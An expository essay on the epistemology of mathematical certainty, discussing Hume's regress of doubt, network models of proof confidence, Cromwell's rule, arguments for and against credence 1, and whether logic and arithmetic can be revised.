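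A third level of reflection can be worthwhile, but only when there is evidence to use. Suppose the solver has often estimated their own reliability, and later feedback showed that each estimate was three percentage points too high. The solver should then lower the 95% to 92% and pay up to $80 for the insurance. The answer to the equation is still x = 16. Almost nobody has records for a fourth or fifth level, so the solver would be guessing.

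Millican makes the same point with a program. Its first part solves equations, and its second part checks the solutions by another method and counts the errors. A third part that assessed the second could only use the same mathematics again, unless someone supplied the right answers.

The philosopher Ted Morris had defended Hume on this point. He argued that if people ought to assess their judgements because those judgements are fallible, it is arbitrary to stop there, since the assessment is fallible too. Millican answers that the reason to assess a judgement is that a record of past successes and failures can improve it, not merely that it is fallible. When there is no further record to use, there is no reason to keep assessing. Endless self-doubt also does badly by Hume's own standard, because it would make people give up methods that have been right more than 90% of the time. This seems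 the better reply, since it doesn't depend on particular numbers. Millican also doubts that Atkinson and Peijnenburg have captured what Hume meant, because Hume would hardly have given the argument such weight if its point were that higher doubts matter less and less.

### Why mathematicians end up certain

Even if the regress stops, ordinary slips still add up in a long proof. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace this problem to Hume as well. They note that at one error in a thousand steps, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Mathematicians do make plenty of slips, and Henri Poincaré claimed that he couldn't add without making mistakes. They should then be less sure of long proofs than of many everyday beliefs, yet they are usually certain of well-known theorems with long proofs.

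The calculation treats a proof as a chain in which every step relies on the one before. Real proofs repeatedly use earlier results, so their claims form a network, and a claim can often be reached in more than one way. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, a single chain of 200 steps contains an error about 18% of the time. With two independent arguments of 100 steps each for the same conclusion, each contains an error about 9.5% of the time, and both do only about 0.9% of the time.

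Viteri and DeDeo also allow what they call abduction, where support runs backwards from a conclusion to the claims that imply it. When Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell proved from their axioms that 1 + 1 = 2, they gave readers a reason to trust the axioms, though no reader became more confident that 1 + 1 = 2.

To find out what such a network does to belief, Viteri and DeDeo borrow the Ising model, which physicists use to study magnets. In a magnet, each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. In the model of a proof, each claim is at any moment either "true" or "false" in the reader's eyes, and tends to agree with the claims it is linked to. A number β sets how strong this tendency is, and corresponds to an error rate per step of

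ε = 1/(1 + e^(2β)).

When β is 0, the error rate is one half and the links have no influence. A β of about 2.3 gives an error rate of 1%.

The simulation starts with a mild bias in favour of the proof: each claim typically has a 75% chance of starting as "true". The program picks claims one by one and compares each with its neighbours. If most neighbours disagree with the claim, it switches. If they are evenly split, it switches half the time. If most agree, it rarely switches, and β determines how rarely. The program continues until it has checked each claim about ten times on average. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time for which it is "true".

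The networks came from 48 proofs in Coq, a proof assistant that checks proofs people write in a formal language. The proofs range from Pythagoras's theorem to the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map). Viteri and DeDeo added four texts: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In these texts, they drew a link only where the author explicitly cites an earlier claim.

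With an error rate of 1% per step, average belief in the final theorem was above 0.99 for about three quarters of the Coq proofs, and above 0.93 for all of them. The network for the four-colour theorem has 12,407 claims. A chain of that many steps would have less than one chance in 10⁵⁴ of containing no errors at that error rate, but belief in the theorem was 0.989. Among the human texts, Euclid and Apollonius scored above 0.999, Wiles 0.941 and Spinoza 0.906. Viteri and DeDeo think Wiles's figure is lower partly because he wrote for experts and didn't cite common results every time he used them, which removes many links from the network.

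Belief stays uncertain while the steps' error rate is high, then jumps almost to certainty as the rate falls past a threshold of roughly 10%. Physicists call such a jump a phase transition. It happens because a claim's influence fades along each path through the network, but the number of paths to other claims can grow with distance. At the threshold, the growth in paths offsets the fading, so one claim can affect another at any distance. A single chain has only one path between claims, so it has no such threshold.

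Disbelief spreads through the network just as easily. Proofs have some protection because their claims form clusters, with many links within each cluster and few between clusters. A reader can become sure of one part of the proof while still doubting the rest, much as a mathematician checks a lemma before going on to the main theorem.

Viteri and DeDeo found that too much trust in the conclusions can lower confidence, an effect they call the abductive paradox. It appeared when they held the strength of the forward links fixed and kept increasing the strength of the backward ones. When the backward links are that strong, the reader's view of the whole proof depends almost entirely on the conclusion. Any doubt about the conclusion spreads to everything beneath it, and even excellent axioms can't offset it. Two theorems that rest on the same axiom can no longer support each other, because that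 support has to pass down from one theorem to the axiom and then up to the other. Too much trust in the forward links causes a similar fall in confidence.

The revised paper appeared in the journal *Cognition* in 2022 as *Epistemic phase transitions in mathematical proofs*, with five human cases, including the algebraist Israel Herstein's textbook *Topics in Algebra*. In that version, Viteri and DeDeo distinguish how a proof establishes its conclusion from how a reader comes to accept that it does. The proof is purely deductive even if the reader uses intuition to judge it. They also point out that the model departs from logic. If a claim follows only from two premises together, believing one of them does not prove the claim, but in the model, belief in either premise makes the claim more credible.

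The model may explain why mathematicians feel certain, but it doesn't show that their certainty is justified. The simulated reader starts out inclined to believe the proof, and one who started out inclined to disbelieve it would presumably become just as certain that it was wrong. Viteri and DeDeo say that a theorem with a faulty proof may have many reasonable consequences, and that people may therefore come to believe it completely but mistakenly. They would need a collection of faulty proofs to find out whether the networks of such proofs have a different shape.

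*Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof that would belong in that collection. In 1970 Noel Baker published a theorem about a class of functions of complex numbers. Other mathematicians relied on the theorem, and some extended his method to new problems. About fifty years later, Lasse Rempe-Gillen noticed that a key step in the proof was false. Some of the later results could be proved in other ways, but others became open questions again, as did Baker's theorem. In this case the many links to other work seem to have made the mistake more convincing.

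### Confidence inside and outside an argument

When an argument gives a probability, a mistake in the argument can matter far more than the probability itself. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, imagines a computer model of an election that gives one candidate 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Even someone with no other information should be much less confident than that, because the chance that a programming mistake ruined the result, or that someone published it with the candidates' names swapped, is greater than one in a billion. Alexander calls the model's figure the internal level of confidence. The external level is how confident a person should be after allowing for mistakes in the model.

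The rule of total probability shows how large the allowance should be when B is replaced with "the argument is sound". Suppose an argument makes its conclusion practically certain, there is a 99% chance that the argument is sound, and the conclusion would have a 50% chance if it weren't. Confidence in the conclusion should then be 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 99.5%. Even if the argument made its conclusion more certain, confidence couldn't rise above this cap. The cap is higher than the chance that the argument is sound because a faulty argument can have a true conclusion.

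For a proved theorem, the internal confidence is 100%, so all the doubt comes from the possibility of a mistake. As Bayer and colleagues recount, mathematicians in the late 19th century accepted two proofs of the four-colour theorem, and both were found to be wrong eleven years later, though the theorem is true. Leslie Lamport, one of the contributors, says there is evidence that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors. A paper with a significant error can still have a true theorem. If a third of papers have such errors and nine in ten of those have true theorems, a reader who knew nothing else about a published theorem should be about 97% confident in it.

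Alexander applied the distinction to a debate about whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the world. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it, and one person inferred that the chance of disaster was one in 10²⁵. But an argument that is 99% likely to be sound can lower a probability by a factor of at most about 100. Physicists who studied the question also found a possible gap in the cosmic ray argument. Black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while slower ones made by the collider might not. The physicists then made a new case for safety using white dwarf stars.

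Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg had made the general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that a scientific risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its main argument is correct. They add that this should affect how people treat such figures even if there is a 90% chance that the paper's own reasoning is wrong. In the earlier test bomb example, allowing for false premises raised the risk from one in a billion to about one in a million. Someone who gives that allowance only 10% weight still arrives at about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

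Some people objected that this would prohibit everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will cause a disaster. But if a safety argument fails, one returns to the credence one would have had without it, which for the pencil was tiny from the start. Alexander makes a similar exception for lotteries. If someone gives Bob one chance in a billion of winning because there are a billion players, they don't have to raise this to allow for mistakes, since a mistake is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else.

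### What checking does to the cap

Checking can raise the cap a great deal if the checks are unlikely to fail together. Maurice, for example, can check his total without repeating the addition by pairing 1 with 1,000, 2 with 999, and so on. There are 500 pairs, and each adds up to 1,001, so the total should be 500 × 1,001 = 500,500. Suppose he gets long additions wrong 5% of the time and the shortcut wrong 1% of the time, independently, and that two wrong answers match one time in a thousand. The chance that both are wrong and agree is then 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.001, or one in two million. Both methods are right about 94% of the time, so if they agree, the chance that the answer is wrong is still about one in two million. Hume's mathematician is also right to become more confident when his friends approve his proof, provided that they went through it themselves.

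Checking can't reduce doubt much below the chance of an error that all the checks share. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that Maurice misread the question and should have added the numbers up to 10,000. If he did misread it, both methods will give the same wrong total, so his doubt can't fall much below one in a thousand, however many ways he does the sum. For the same reason, running a program twice doesn't reveal a bug in it. A proof assistant catches slips that human readers miss, but not a mistake in how someone stated the theorem.

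The same goes for proofs. Suppose a proof has a 1% chance of being wrong, and each reader who checks it finds nine errors in ten and never objects to a correct proof. If the readers' oversights are independent, the chance of an error falls to about 0.1% after one reader finds nothing wrong, 0.01% after two and 0.001% after three. But if one error in ten is of a kind that everyone in the field overlooks, the chance stays at about 0.1% even after a hundred readers find nothing wrong. Baker's proof may have contained an error of that kind, or the people who built on his theorem may have trusted the proof without checking it.

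## Should any mathematical belief have probability exactly 1?

If some doubt remains after every check, it seems that no credence should be exactly 1. But the axioms of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, and few people would give even a one-in-a-billion chance that "if it is raining, it is raining" is false.

### Bets that must pay

The Dutch book argument for certainty in logical truths needs only one bet. An agent with credence 0.99 in "it is raining or it is not raining" will accept 99 cents for a bet that must pay out $1, and so loses a cent whatever the weather. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, points out that the argument would be worthless if agents who obeyed the probability axioms also faced sure losses. In 1955, John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman each ruled this out by proving that no set of bets at prices that obey the axioms guarantees a loss.

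Whether the argument covers arithmetic depends on the version of the axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three. One requires certainty in propositional tautologies and another in all logical truths, but neither covers "2 + 2 = 4". The third requires certainty in every necessary truth, meaning every truth that could not have been otherwise, and most philosophers think this includes the truths of arithmetic. If they are right, anyone who sells a bet that pays $1 if 2 + 2 = 4 for 99 cents is bound to lose a cent.

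But many philosophers also think that water is necessarily H₂O. A chemist in 1700 who sold a bet on that for 50 cents was bound to lose too, yet the chemist's doubt was not irrational. Hájek uses this example to show that some sure losses are not a sign of irrationality. He thinks the argument is about losses that an agent could in principle detect by reasoning alone. Nobody can discover the composition of water that way. People can work out that 2 + 2 = 4 that way, but only if they already have the axioms for addition. So the betting argument gives a reason to be certain of arithmetic only if reasoning alone can also establish the axioms, which someone who doubts them would deny.

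Even in logic, the credence that fits the evidence may not be the betting price that avoids a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent that must post a price for a bet that pays $1 if a complicated sentence is true. The agent knows that the sentence is either a logical truth or a contradiction, but not which. If it posts 50 cents, a bookie who knows the answer can take 50 cents from it. If it posts $1 or nothing, it may be right and lose nothing. But it has no evidence either way, so it would be strange for it to become certain just for a chance of avoiding the loss. Hájek accepts that this standard of rationality is an ideal for logically omniscient agents, not for people.

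### Why a credence of 1 is permanent

The main argument against a credence of 1 is that an agent that conditionalises can never lower it. Suppose P(A) = 1, so that P(not-A) = 0, and let E be any evidence with a credence above zero. "Not-A and E" entails not-A, so its credence is 0 as well. Therefore

P(A and E) = P(E) − P(not-A and E) = P(E),

and P(A given E) = P(A and E)/P(E) = 1.

If E had a credence of 0, the last step would divide by zero and the rule would give no answer. Updating on any other evidence by this rule leaves the agent just as certain as before.

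Even a tiny doubt can greatly change how an agent responds to evidence. Suppose one agent has credence 0.999999 in A and another has credence 1. Both then see evidence that is 100 million times more probable if A is false than if A is true. The first agent's credence in A falls to about 1%, while the second agent's stays at 1 if Bayes' rule applies at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Infinite Certainty* (2008) quotes Rafal Smigrodski, who thought that a person could give less than full credence to the mathematics behind Bayes's rule and still use the rule in practice. Smigrodski granted that he might be entitled to certainty about something, but he disliked that he could never undo that certainty.

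The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid credences of 0 and 1 "Cromwell's rule", after a letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". The rule usually has an exception for logical truths, and some people who state it give "2 + 2 = 4" as an example.

A betting argument also supports Cromwell's rule. Someone who is certain that it will rain tomorrow regards $1 as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains. At best they get their dollar back, and if it doesn't rain they lose it. As Hájek recounts, Abner Shimony showed in 1955 that anyone who is certain of something that their evidence doesn't entail is open to bets like this. The exception for logic fits this argument, because a $1 bet on a logical truth can't lose. Arithmetic is less clear. If every outcome that logic permits has to be considered, the axioms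 of arithmetic are false in some of them, and Shimony's argument counts against being certain that 2 + 2 = 4. If arithmetic is true in every outcome, the argument doesn't count against that certainty.

Shimony's condition also conflicts with conditionalisation. An agent that conditionalises on a report of rain becomes certain of the report, even though the report is not a logical truth. Hájek notes that the philosopher John Earman saw this as a serious problem within Bayesianism, since Bayesians like both conditionalisation and arguments from bets.

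The exception for logic is hard to apply. It covers logical truths, but a fallible reasoner can only apply it to sentences it believes are logical truths. If the reasoner is wrong about one in 10,000 of these sentences, giving them all credence 1 makes those mistakes permanent.

### One mistake in ten thousand

Yudkowsky rejects the exception. He thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 is always and exactly true, but that nobody should have a credence of 1 in it. When well-calibrated people are 99% confident in each of many statements, about 99% of those statements are true. So he thinks that if you claim to be 99.99% confident that 2 + 2 = 4, you imply that you could make 10,000 independent statements, each equally certain, and be wrong about once. He thinks this might be possible for statements like 2 + 2 = 4, which is extremely simple, fits what people see when they count things, and is quietly taken for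 granted by everyone. He doesn't think it is possible for statements like "53 is a prime number".

Each further 9 in a stated probability makes the claim more ambitious. At one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day, a million statements would take about a year. Yudkowsky writes that a trillion would take a hundred lifetimes, but at the same pace they would take about 950,000 years, or more than ten thousand lifetimes. This miscalculation is an example of the kind of error his essay warns about.

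To support the claim about 53, Yudkowsky cites a conversation that Peter de Blanc (2008) published in a post with the same title. De Blanc was chatting online with a friend, who agreed to pay $100 if 7 turned out not to be prime. The friend then accepted the same bet on 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, refused it on 27, and continued through the odd numbers. He correctly refused 33, 39 and 49, but then accepted 51, which is 3 × 17.

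Chris Hallquist replied in 2013 with *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain That 53 Is Prime*. If a number is not prime, it has a prime factor no greater than its square root. The square root of 53 is less than 8, so only 2, 3, 5 and 7 need checking. 53 is odd and doesn't end in 5. The nearest multiples of 3 are 51 and 54, and the nearest multiples of 7 are 49 and 56. Therefore 53 is prime. Hallquist thinks that someone good at school mathematics who has just gone through these steps can be at least 99.99% confident of the result.

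Hallquist took his main objection from a comment by Stuart Armstrong. If a well-calibrated person is 99.99% confident of each of 10,000 statements, then on average one of the statements is false. But someone who is 99.99% confident of one statement may not be able to think of 9,999 more that are equally certain. Anyone who tried would get careless. Hallquist started his own list and soon typed "1 + 0 = 10" when he meant "1 + 9 = 10". De Blanc's friend lost because he didn't check whether he was as sure of 51 as he had been of 7.

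It is hard to decide which statements count as equally certain, and counting past mistakes can't settle the question. The friend accepted 13 bets and was right about 12 of them, so if "53 is prime" is the same kind of claim, it should get a credence of about 92%. If it belongs with claims that a competent person has just proved by trying four small divisors, the error rate must be far lower. The rate is presumably lower still for primes below 100 that appear in every printed table.

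Yudkowsky had noticed a related inconsistency in his own views. He said that a device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the Large Hadron Collider did, which implies that he put the collider's risk below one in a million. But he didn't believe that he could make a million statements as well supported as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. Hallquist gives a practical reason not to solve this by rounding confidence down. Someone who ran a 0.1% risk of death every day would live less than three years on average, so a person who put the risk of dying from leaving the house at 0.1%, just to avoid claiming certainty, might never go out.

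Hallquist still agrees that nobody should give any statement a credence of 1. There also seems to be a limit on how many 9s anyone can justify in a credence. Cook (2010), in *probability a number is prime*, considers computer tests that show with high probability that a 200-digit number is prime. In one common test, a number that isn't prime passes each round at most a quarter of the time, so it passes 84 rounds less than once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Cook doubts that anyone should believe such a figure, because a software bug or hardware fault is much more likely. The same kind of limit applies to the claim that 53 is prime, though people have checked it in so many ways that the limit must be well above 99.99%.

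Calibration alone doesn't rule out a credence of exactly 1. A person who was certain of ten true sentences would be perfectly calibrated about them. The argument gives reason to doubt that people can pick such sentences without ever including a false one.

### What would persuade someone that 2 + 2 = 3

A reader named Cihan Baran told Yudkowsky that he couldn't conceive of a situation that would make 2 + 2 = 4 false, and that perhaps for this reason his belief in it was unconditional. In *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*, Yudkowsky says he can't conceive of one either, but can easily imagine a situation that would convince him that 2 + 2 = 3. In it, he wakes up, puts two earplugs next to two others, and sees three. He also gets three when he pictures the sum in his mind, uses a calculator or checks Google. Only his memory gives four. He would conclude that something had damaged his memory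 or that someone had tampered with it. He now believes that 2 + 2 = 4 on the same kind of evidence, namely what he sees, what he can picture and what other people agree on.

One could object that the story describes brain damage, not persuasion. A person who understands the one-line proof from the axioms for addition can go through it again at any time, and would have to lose that ability before the earplugs could convince them that 2 + 2 = 3. This seems right about the story, in which 2 + 2 is still 4 and the narrator has been misled. But it doesn't support a credence of 1. If the narrator became certain that 2 + 2 = 3 and later regained the ability to follow the proof, conditionalisation would never correct him, because it can't lower a credence of 1 even when the belief is false.

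### Infinitely strong evidence

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments depends on converting probabilities to odds. The odds on a statement are its probability divided by one minus its probability. Evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true divided by its probability if the statement is false. In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, a bell rings 20% of the time if a hidden die shows 1, and 10% of the time if the die shows anything else. The odds on a 1 are 1:5 before the bell rings. Hearing it doubles them to 2:5, a probability of 2/7, or about 29%.

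If one takes logarithms, evidence is added instead of multiplied. Yudkowsky uses decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds:

| Credence | Odds | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 20 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 40 |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 | 50 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

A statement with a credence of 0.0001 is at about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times more probable if the statement is true adds 20 decibels, which raises the credence to about 1%. Moving from 0.502 to 0.503 takes less than 0.02 decibels of evidence, while moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10 decibels, though the second step looks much smaller. Raising any of these credences to 1 would take infinitely strong evidence.

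Infinitely strong evidence is evidence that couldn't have turned up if the statement were false. A correct proof would qualify, but a person only observes an argument that looks like a correct proof, and false statements sometimes have those too. If such arguments turn up a thousandth as often for false statements as for true ones, seeing one adds 30 decibels of evidence, which raises a credence from 50% to 99.9%. A second, independent argument of this kind adds another 30 and reduces the doubt to one in a million. This is a good explanation of why nobody reaches a credence of 1 through evidence, but it isn't a reason against starting with one, as the axioms require for logical truths. To rule that out, Yudkowsky needs a separate argument, that such a credence would be permanent.

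### Can probability do without 0 and 1?

Yudkowsky's "0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities" makes a stronger claim than Cromwell's rule, since one can avoid using 0 and 1 as credences and still accept that they are probabilities. If 1 is not a probability, then "A or not-A" has no probability, because A and not-A exclude each other and P(A) + P(not-A) is 1. Yudkowsky admits that mathematicians would have to find new proofs of the theorems that assume the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1. He is right that a real die is not certain to show a number from 1 to 6, because it may land on its edge or a meteor may hit it, but "it will show a number from 1 to 6, or it will not" covers those cases too.

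Lowering the total probability slightly below 1 doesn't express any doubt about logic. Suppose someone gives "A or not-A" a credence of 0.99 but keeps the other axioms and the rule that logically equivalent sentences have equal credences. All tautologies are equivalent, so they all get 0.99, and P(A) + P(not-A) is 0.99 for every A. Dividing every credence by 0.99 gives back ordinary probabilities, so this person has the same opinions as before on a scale that stops at 0.99.

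Probability 0 can't be removed either. A is equivalent to "A, or both B and not-B", and the two parts exclude each other. So P(A) = P(A) + P(B and not-B), and the contradiction must have probability 0. Some possible events also have probability 0. If a number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it is exactly 1/2 must be 0, because otherwise the probabilities of enough equally likely points would add up to more than 1.

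These replies show that the probability calculus requires probabilities of 0 and 1 for some sentences. To doubt a tautology, an agent has to give up either additivity or the rule that logically equivalent sentences get the same probability. But the replies don't extend to arithmetic, because the calculus works just as well for an agent with credence 0.999999 in the axioms of PA as for one with credence 1.

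### Certain now, but open to correction

A credence of 1 is permanent only if conditionalisation is the only way to change it. Suppose that a copying error makes a program store "9,973 is composite" with a credence of 1, when 9,973 is in fact prime. A coherent program that was certain of arithmetic would already be certain that 9,973 is prime, so the example has to treat the question as open. The program then runs a routine that divides 9,973 by each of the 25 primes below 100, which is enough because 100² is more than 9,973. The routine reports no divisor. Suppose that it always reports this for a prime and, because of rare faults, also for one composite number in a million.

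If the program conditionalises on the report, its credence that 9,973 is composite stays at 1. It must also become certain that the routine malfunctioned, since only a fault could produce this report for a composite number. After ten more runs with the same result, it would be certain of eleven malfunctions. If it had stored the entry with a credence of 0.999999, the first report would have lowered that credence to about 50%, and a second, independent report would have lowered it to about one in a million.

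The philosopher Isaac Levi held that one can be certain of something and still be able to give it up. As Bengt Hansson explains, Levi distinguished infallibility from incorrigibility and thought that many writers, including Peirce, had missed the difference. People treat a belief as infallible if they don't regard anything inconsistent with it as a serious possibility. A belief is incorrigible if the person who holds it could never have good reason to give it up. Levi thought that people are entitled to treat many ordinary beliefs as infallible, not only those about logic and mathematics. In *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible*, Levi (2016) says that good reasons for changing a belief depend on the goals of an inquiry, and that inquirers should aim to gain valuable information while avoiding error.

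On Levi's view, the program may fully believe both the stored entry and the routine's results. Once the routine reports no divisor, these beliefs contradict each other, and the program has a good reason to give one of them up. If it decides that it would lose less useful information by dropping the entry, it can treat the question as open, run the routine again and become certain that 9,973 is prime. Without such a contradiction, it is hard to see why someone who is certain of a belief would ever give it up, since they would think they were only losing a truth.

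Levi himself didn't apply this to mathematics. He put the truths of logic, set theory and mathematics into a minimal body of knowledge that no inquirer can give up. The false entry about 9,973 doesn't belong there, but the program can't detect this from the entry alone.

Michael Titelbaum's book *Quitting Certainties* proposes a rule for what credences to have after losing a certainty. The book is about memory loss and claims whose truth depends on context, such as "today is Monday", not about mistakes in arithmetic. Conditionalisation handles such cases badly because people who forget something they were certain of should become less sure of it, and conditionalisation never lowers a credence of 1. In most cases, Titelbaum's rule amounts to going back to one's original credences and conditionalising them on whatever one is certain of now, so a lost certainty has no further effect.

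Suppose the program deletes the entry about 9,973 and returns to its original credences. There are 3,600 four-digit numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and 1,061 of them are prime, so its credence that 9,973 is composite should return to about 71%. The routine's report then lowers that credence to about two in a million. But Titelbaum's framework takes the list of certainties at each time as given, so something outside the framework has to determine whether the program deletes the entry.

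Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem by not treating evidence as certain in the first place. The philosopher C. I. Lewis had argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Jeffrey answered that it is "probabilities all the way down", a view he called radical probabilism. When experience changes the credence in B without making it 0 or 1, his rule for any other statement A is

P_new(A) = P_old(A given B) × P_new(B) + P_old(A given not-B) × P_new(not-B).

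On this approach, the program might give the entry a credence of 0.9999, based on a known error rate of about one entry in 10,000. If it were certain that the routine had reported no divisor, its credence that 9,973 is composite would fall to about 1%. But suppose the output is garbled and the program is only 98% sure that it reads "no divisor". If the output actually reads "divisor found", 9,973 is certainly composite. The new credence is then 0.01 × 0.98 + 1 × 0.02, or about 3%, and a clearer copy of the output could still raise or lower it. Hájek notes that David Lewis regarded Jeffrey's rule as a fallback for non-ideal agents, since he thought that ideal agents learn by becoming certain of things.

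Jeffrey's rule prevents new certainties but can't remove one the program already has. If the old credence that 9,973 is composite was 1, then both conditional credences are also 1, and the new credence is 1 × 0.98 + 1 × 0.02 = 1. A program that adopted the rule only after storing the wrong entry would need another way to correct it.

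## Can the rules of logic and the axioms of arithmetic be revised?

The false entry "9,973 is composite" is a sentence in the program's memory, which the program can delete or assign a lower credence. The routine that tests 9,973 for divisors is a series of steps that the program carries out. Logic also involves both sentences and rules. "If it is raining, it is raining" is a sentence, which a person can believe or doubt. Modus ponens is the rule that leads from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", and a person has this rule if they make such inferences. Philosophers have proposed revising both, but revising a sentence is much easier to explain than revising a rule.

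### Why a rule can't be one more premise

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the two characters discuss a step from Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet the conditional "if A and B are true, Z must be true", and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. The Tortoise grants the conditional when Achilles asks, and Achilles writes it down as C. But the Tortoise says someone could accept A, B and C and still not see that Z must be true if they are. Achilles adds D, "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true", and the Tortoise makes the same complaint. Months later Achilles has written down about a thousand premises, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

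Carroll did not state a moral for his dialogue. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), who wrote an introduction to it, the dialogue drew no response in his lifetime, though philosophers have discussed it widely since. The usual lesson is that Achilles keeps adding true sentences to a list when he needs to make an inference, and nobody can get from a list of sentences to a conclusion without making one.

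Suppose a program's memory holds A and ten thousand true conditionals, including "if A then B". The program will derive nothing until a programmer adds an instruction such as "when memory contains 'A' and 'if A then B', add 'B'". Storing a credence of 0.999 in the sentence "modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood" wouldn't change that instruction, just as storing a doubt about 2 + 2 = 4 wouldn't change the processor's arithmetic.

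So a reasoner can doubt any sentence, including sentences that describe its own rules, but it must follow some rules without first consulting a premise about them. This also answers common_law's question about how anyone who doubts inferences could complete a deduction. They simply make the inference, and they need no premise that permits it. Making an inference doesn't show that it is correct, or that they could never come to make different ones.

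### Mill, Carnap and Quine

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill treated arithmetic as very general knowledge drawn from experience. He thought "three is two and one" states a fact about collections, such as that one can separate three pebbles into two and one. He took a similar view of the law of non-contradiction, which says that no statement is both true and false. If Mill is right, arithmetic has enormous support, but of the same kind as any other generalisation from experience, so new experience could in principle overturn it.

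The logician Gottlob Frege replied in 1884 that Mill had confused arithmetic with its applications. Pouring two litres of one liquid into five litres of another gives seven litres only if mixing them doesn't change the volume. A litre of water and a litre of alcohol make slightly less than two litres when mixed, but nobody concludes that 1 + 1 is less than 2. Frege also asked what observed fact the definition of 777,864 was supposed to describe.

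Rudolf Carnap thought the rules of logic were part of a language. Under the "principle of tolerance" in his *Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), anyone may set up a language with whatever rules they like, as long as they state the rules clearly. If a language includes the law of excluded middle, "P or not P", experience can't count against the law within that language. Scientists may move to a language without the law if they find it more useful. The move wouldn't show that they had been wrong to use the law, just as changing the castling rule in chess wouldn't show that earlier players had castled wrongly.

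W. V. Quine used a version of Carroll's regress to argue against the idea that logic rests on conventions. As Cohnitz and Nicolai explain in *How to adopt a logic*, Quine pointed out that there are infinitely many logical truths, so the conventions would have to be general. Deriving a particular logical truth from a general convention requires a logical inference, so people need some logic before they can apply the conventions. Quine considered the reply that people adopt the conventions through their behaviour and put them into words later. But he thought such behaviour would be hard to distinguish from firmly held belief, and that the word "convention" would then explain nothing.

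Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that we test beliefs against experience together. A prediction follows from many beliefs, so when it fails, a scientist can choose which of them to give up. People usually give up whatever disturbs the rest least. Some experiences would lead them to drop only the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Dropping a law of logic would disturb almost all their beliefs, so they rarely consider it. On this view, a chemist who mixes one litre each of two liquids and gets less than two litres could give up 1 + 1 = 2, but concluding that mixing changes the volume would disturb far fewer beliefs.

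Quine concluded that "no statement is immune to revision", which rules out the unrevisable core of logic and mathematics that Levi accepted. He noted that some people had already proposed dropping the law of excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics, and he saw no difference in principle between this and the shift from Newton to Einstein. He agreed with Carnap that choosing a language is a matter of convenience, provided that Carnap said the same of choosing a scientific hypothesis. Carnap couldn't say so because he needed a sharp distinction between statements true by virtue of language and statements that depend on facts, and Quine denied that anyone had drawn one.

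Quine's account fits axioms well, because axioms are sentences, but it fits rules less well. He describes logical laws as further statements in the system, and Carroll's dialogue shows that statements can't connect a theory to its predictions without rules of inference.

### Putnam and quantum mechanics

Hilary Putnam took up Quine's suggestion in *Is Logic Empirical?* (1968), but he proposed changing a different law, the distributive law. Under this law, "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". Putnam thought quantum mechanics gave physicists a reason to reject it, much as relativity had given them a reason to reject Euclid's geometry as a description of space.

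An electron's spin can show how the law might fail. Measured vertically, the spin is always up or down, and measured horizontally, it is always left or right. No state of the electron fixes both answers. In a simplified version of the mathematics, each of the four statements is a line through one point on a flat sheet:

- "Up" is a vertical line and "down" is a horizontal one.
- "Left" and "right" are the two diagonals.
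- "A and B" is whatever the two lines have in common.
- "A or B" is the smallest flat space that contains both lines.

"Up or down" is therefore the whole sheet, so it is always true. "Right and (up or down)" is the part of the sheet on the "right" line, which is the whole line. But "right and up" is only the point where two lines cross, which stands for something that is never true. "Right and down" is the same point, so joining the two with "or" still gives only that point. So for an electron whose spin is to the right, "right and (up or down)" is true and "(right and up) or (right and down)" is false.

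Mathematicians accept this calculation and do it with ordinary logic, including the distributive law. The dispute is about whether it has anything to do with "and" and "or". Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, wonder whether anyone can think a thought whose parts combine as the lines do. If no one can, Putnam has described a useful operation on lines without revising the logic of "and" and "or". Saul Kripke was harsher, and the abstract of his *The Question of Logic* (2023), as PhilArchive gives it, calls the proposal "not really coherent".

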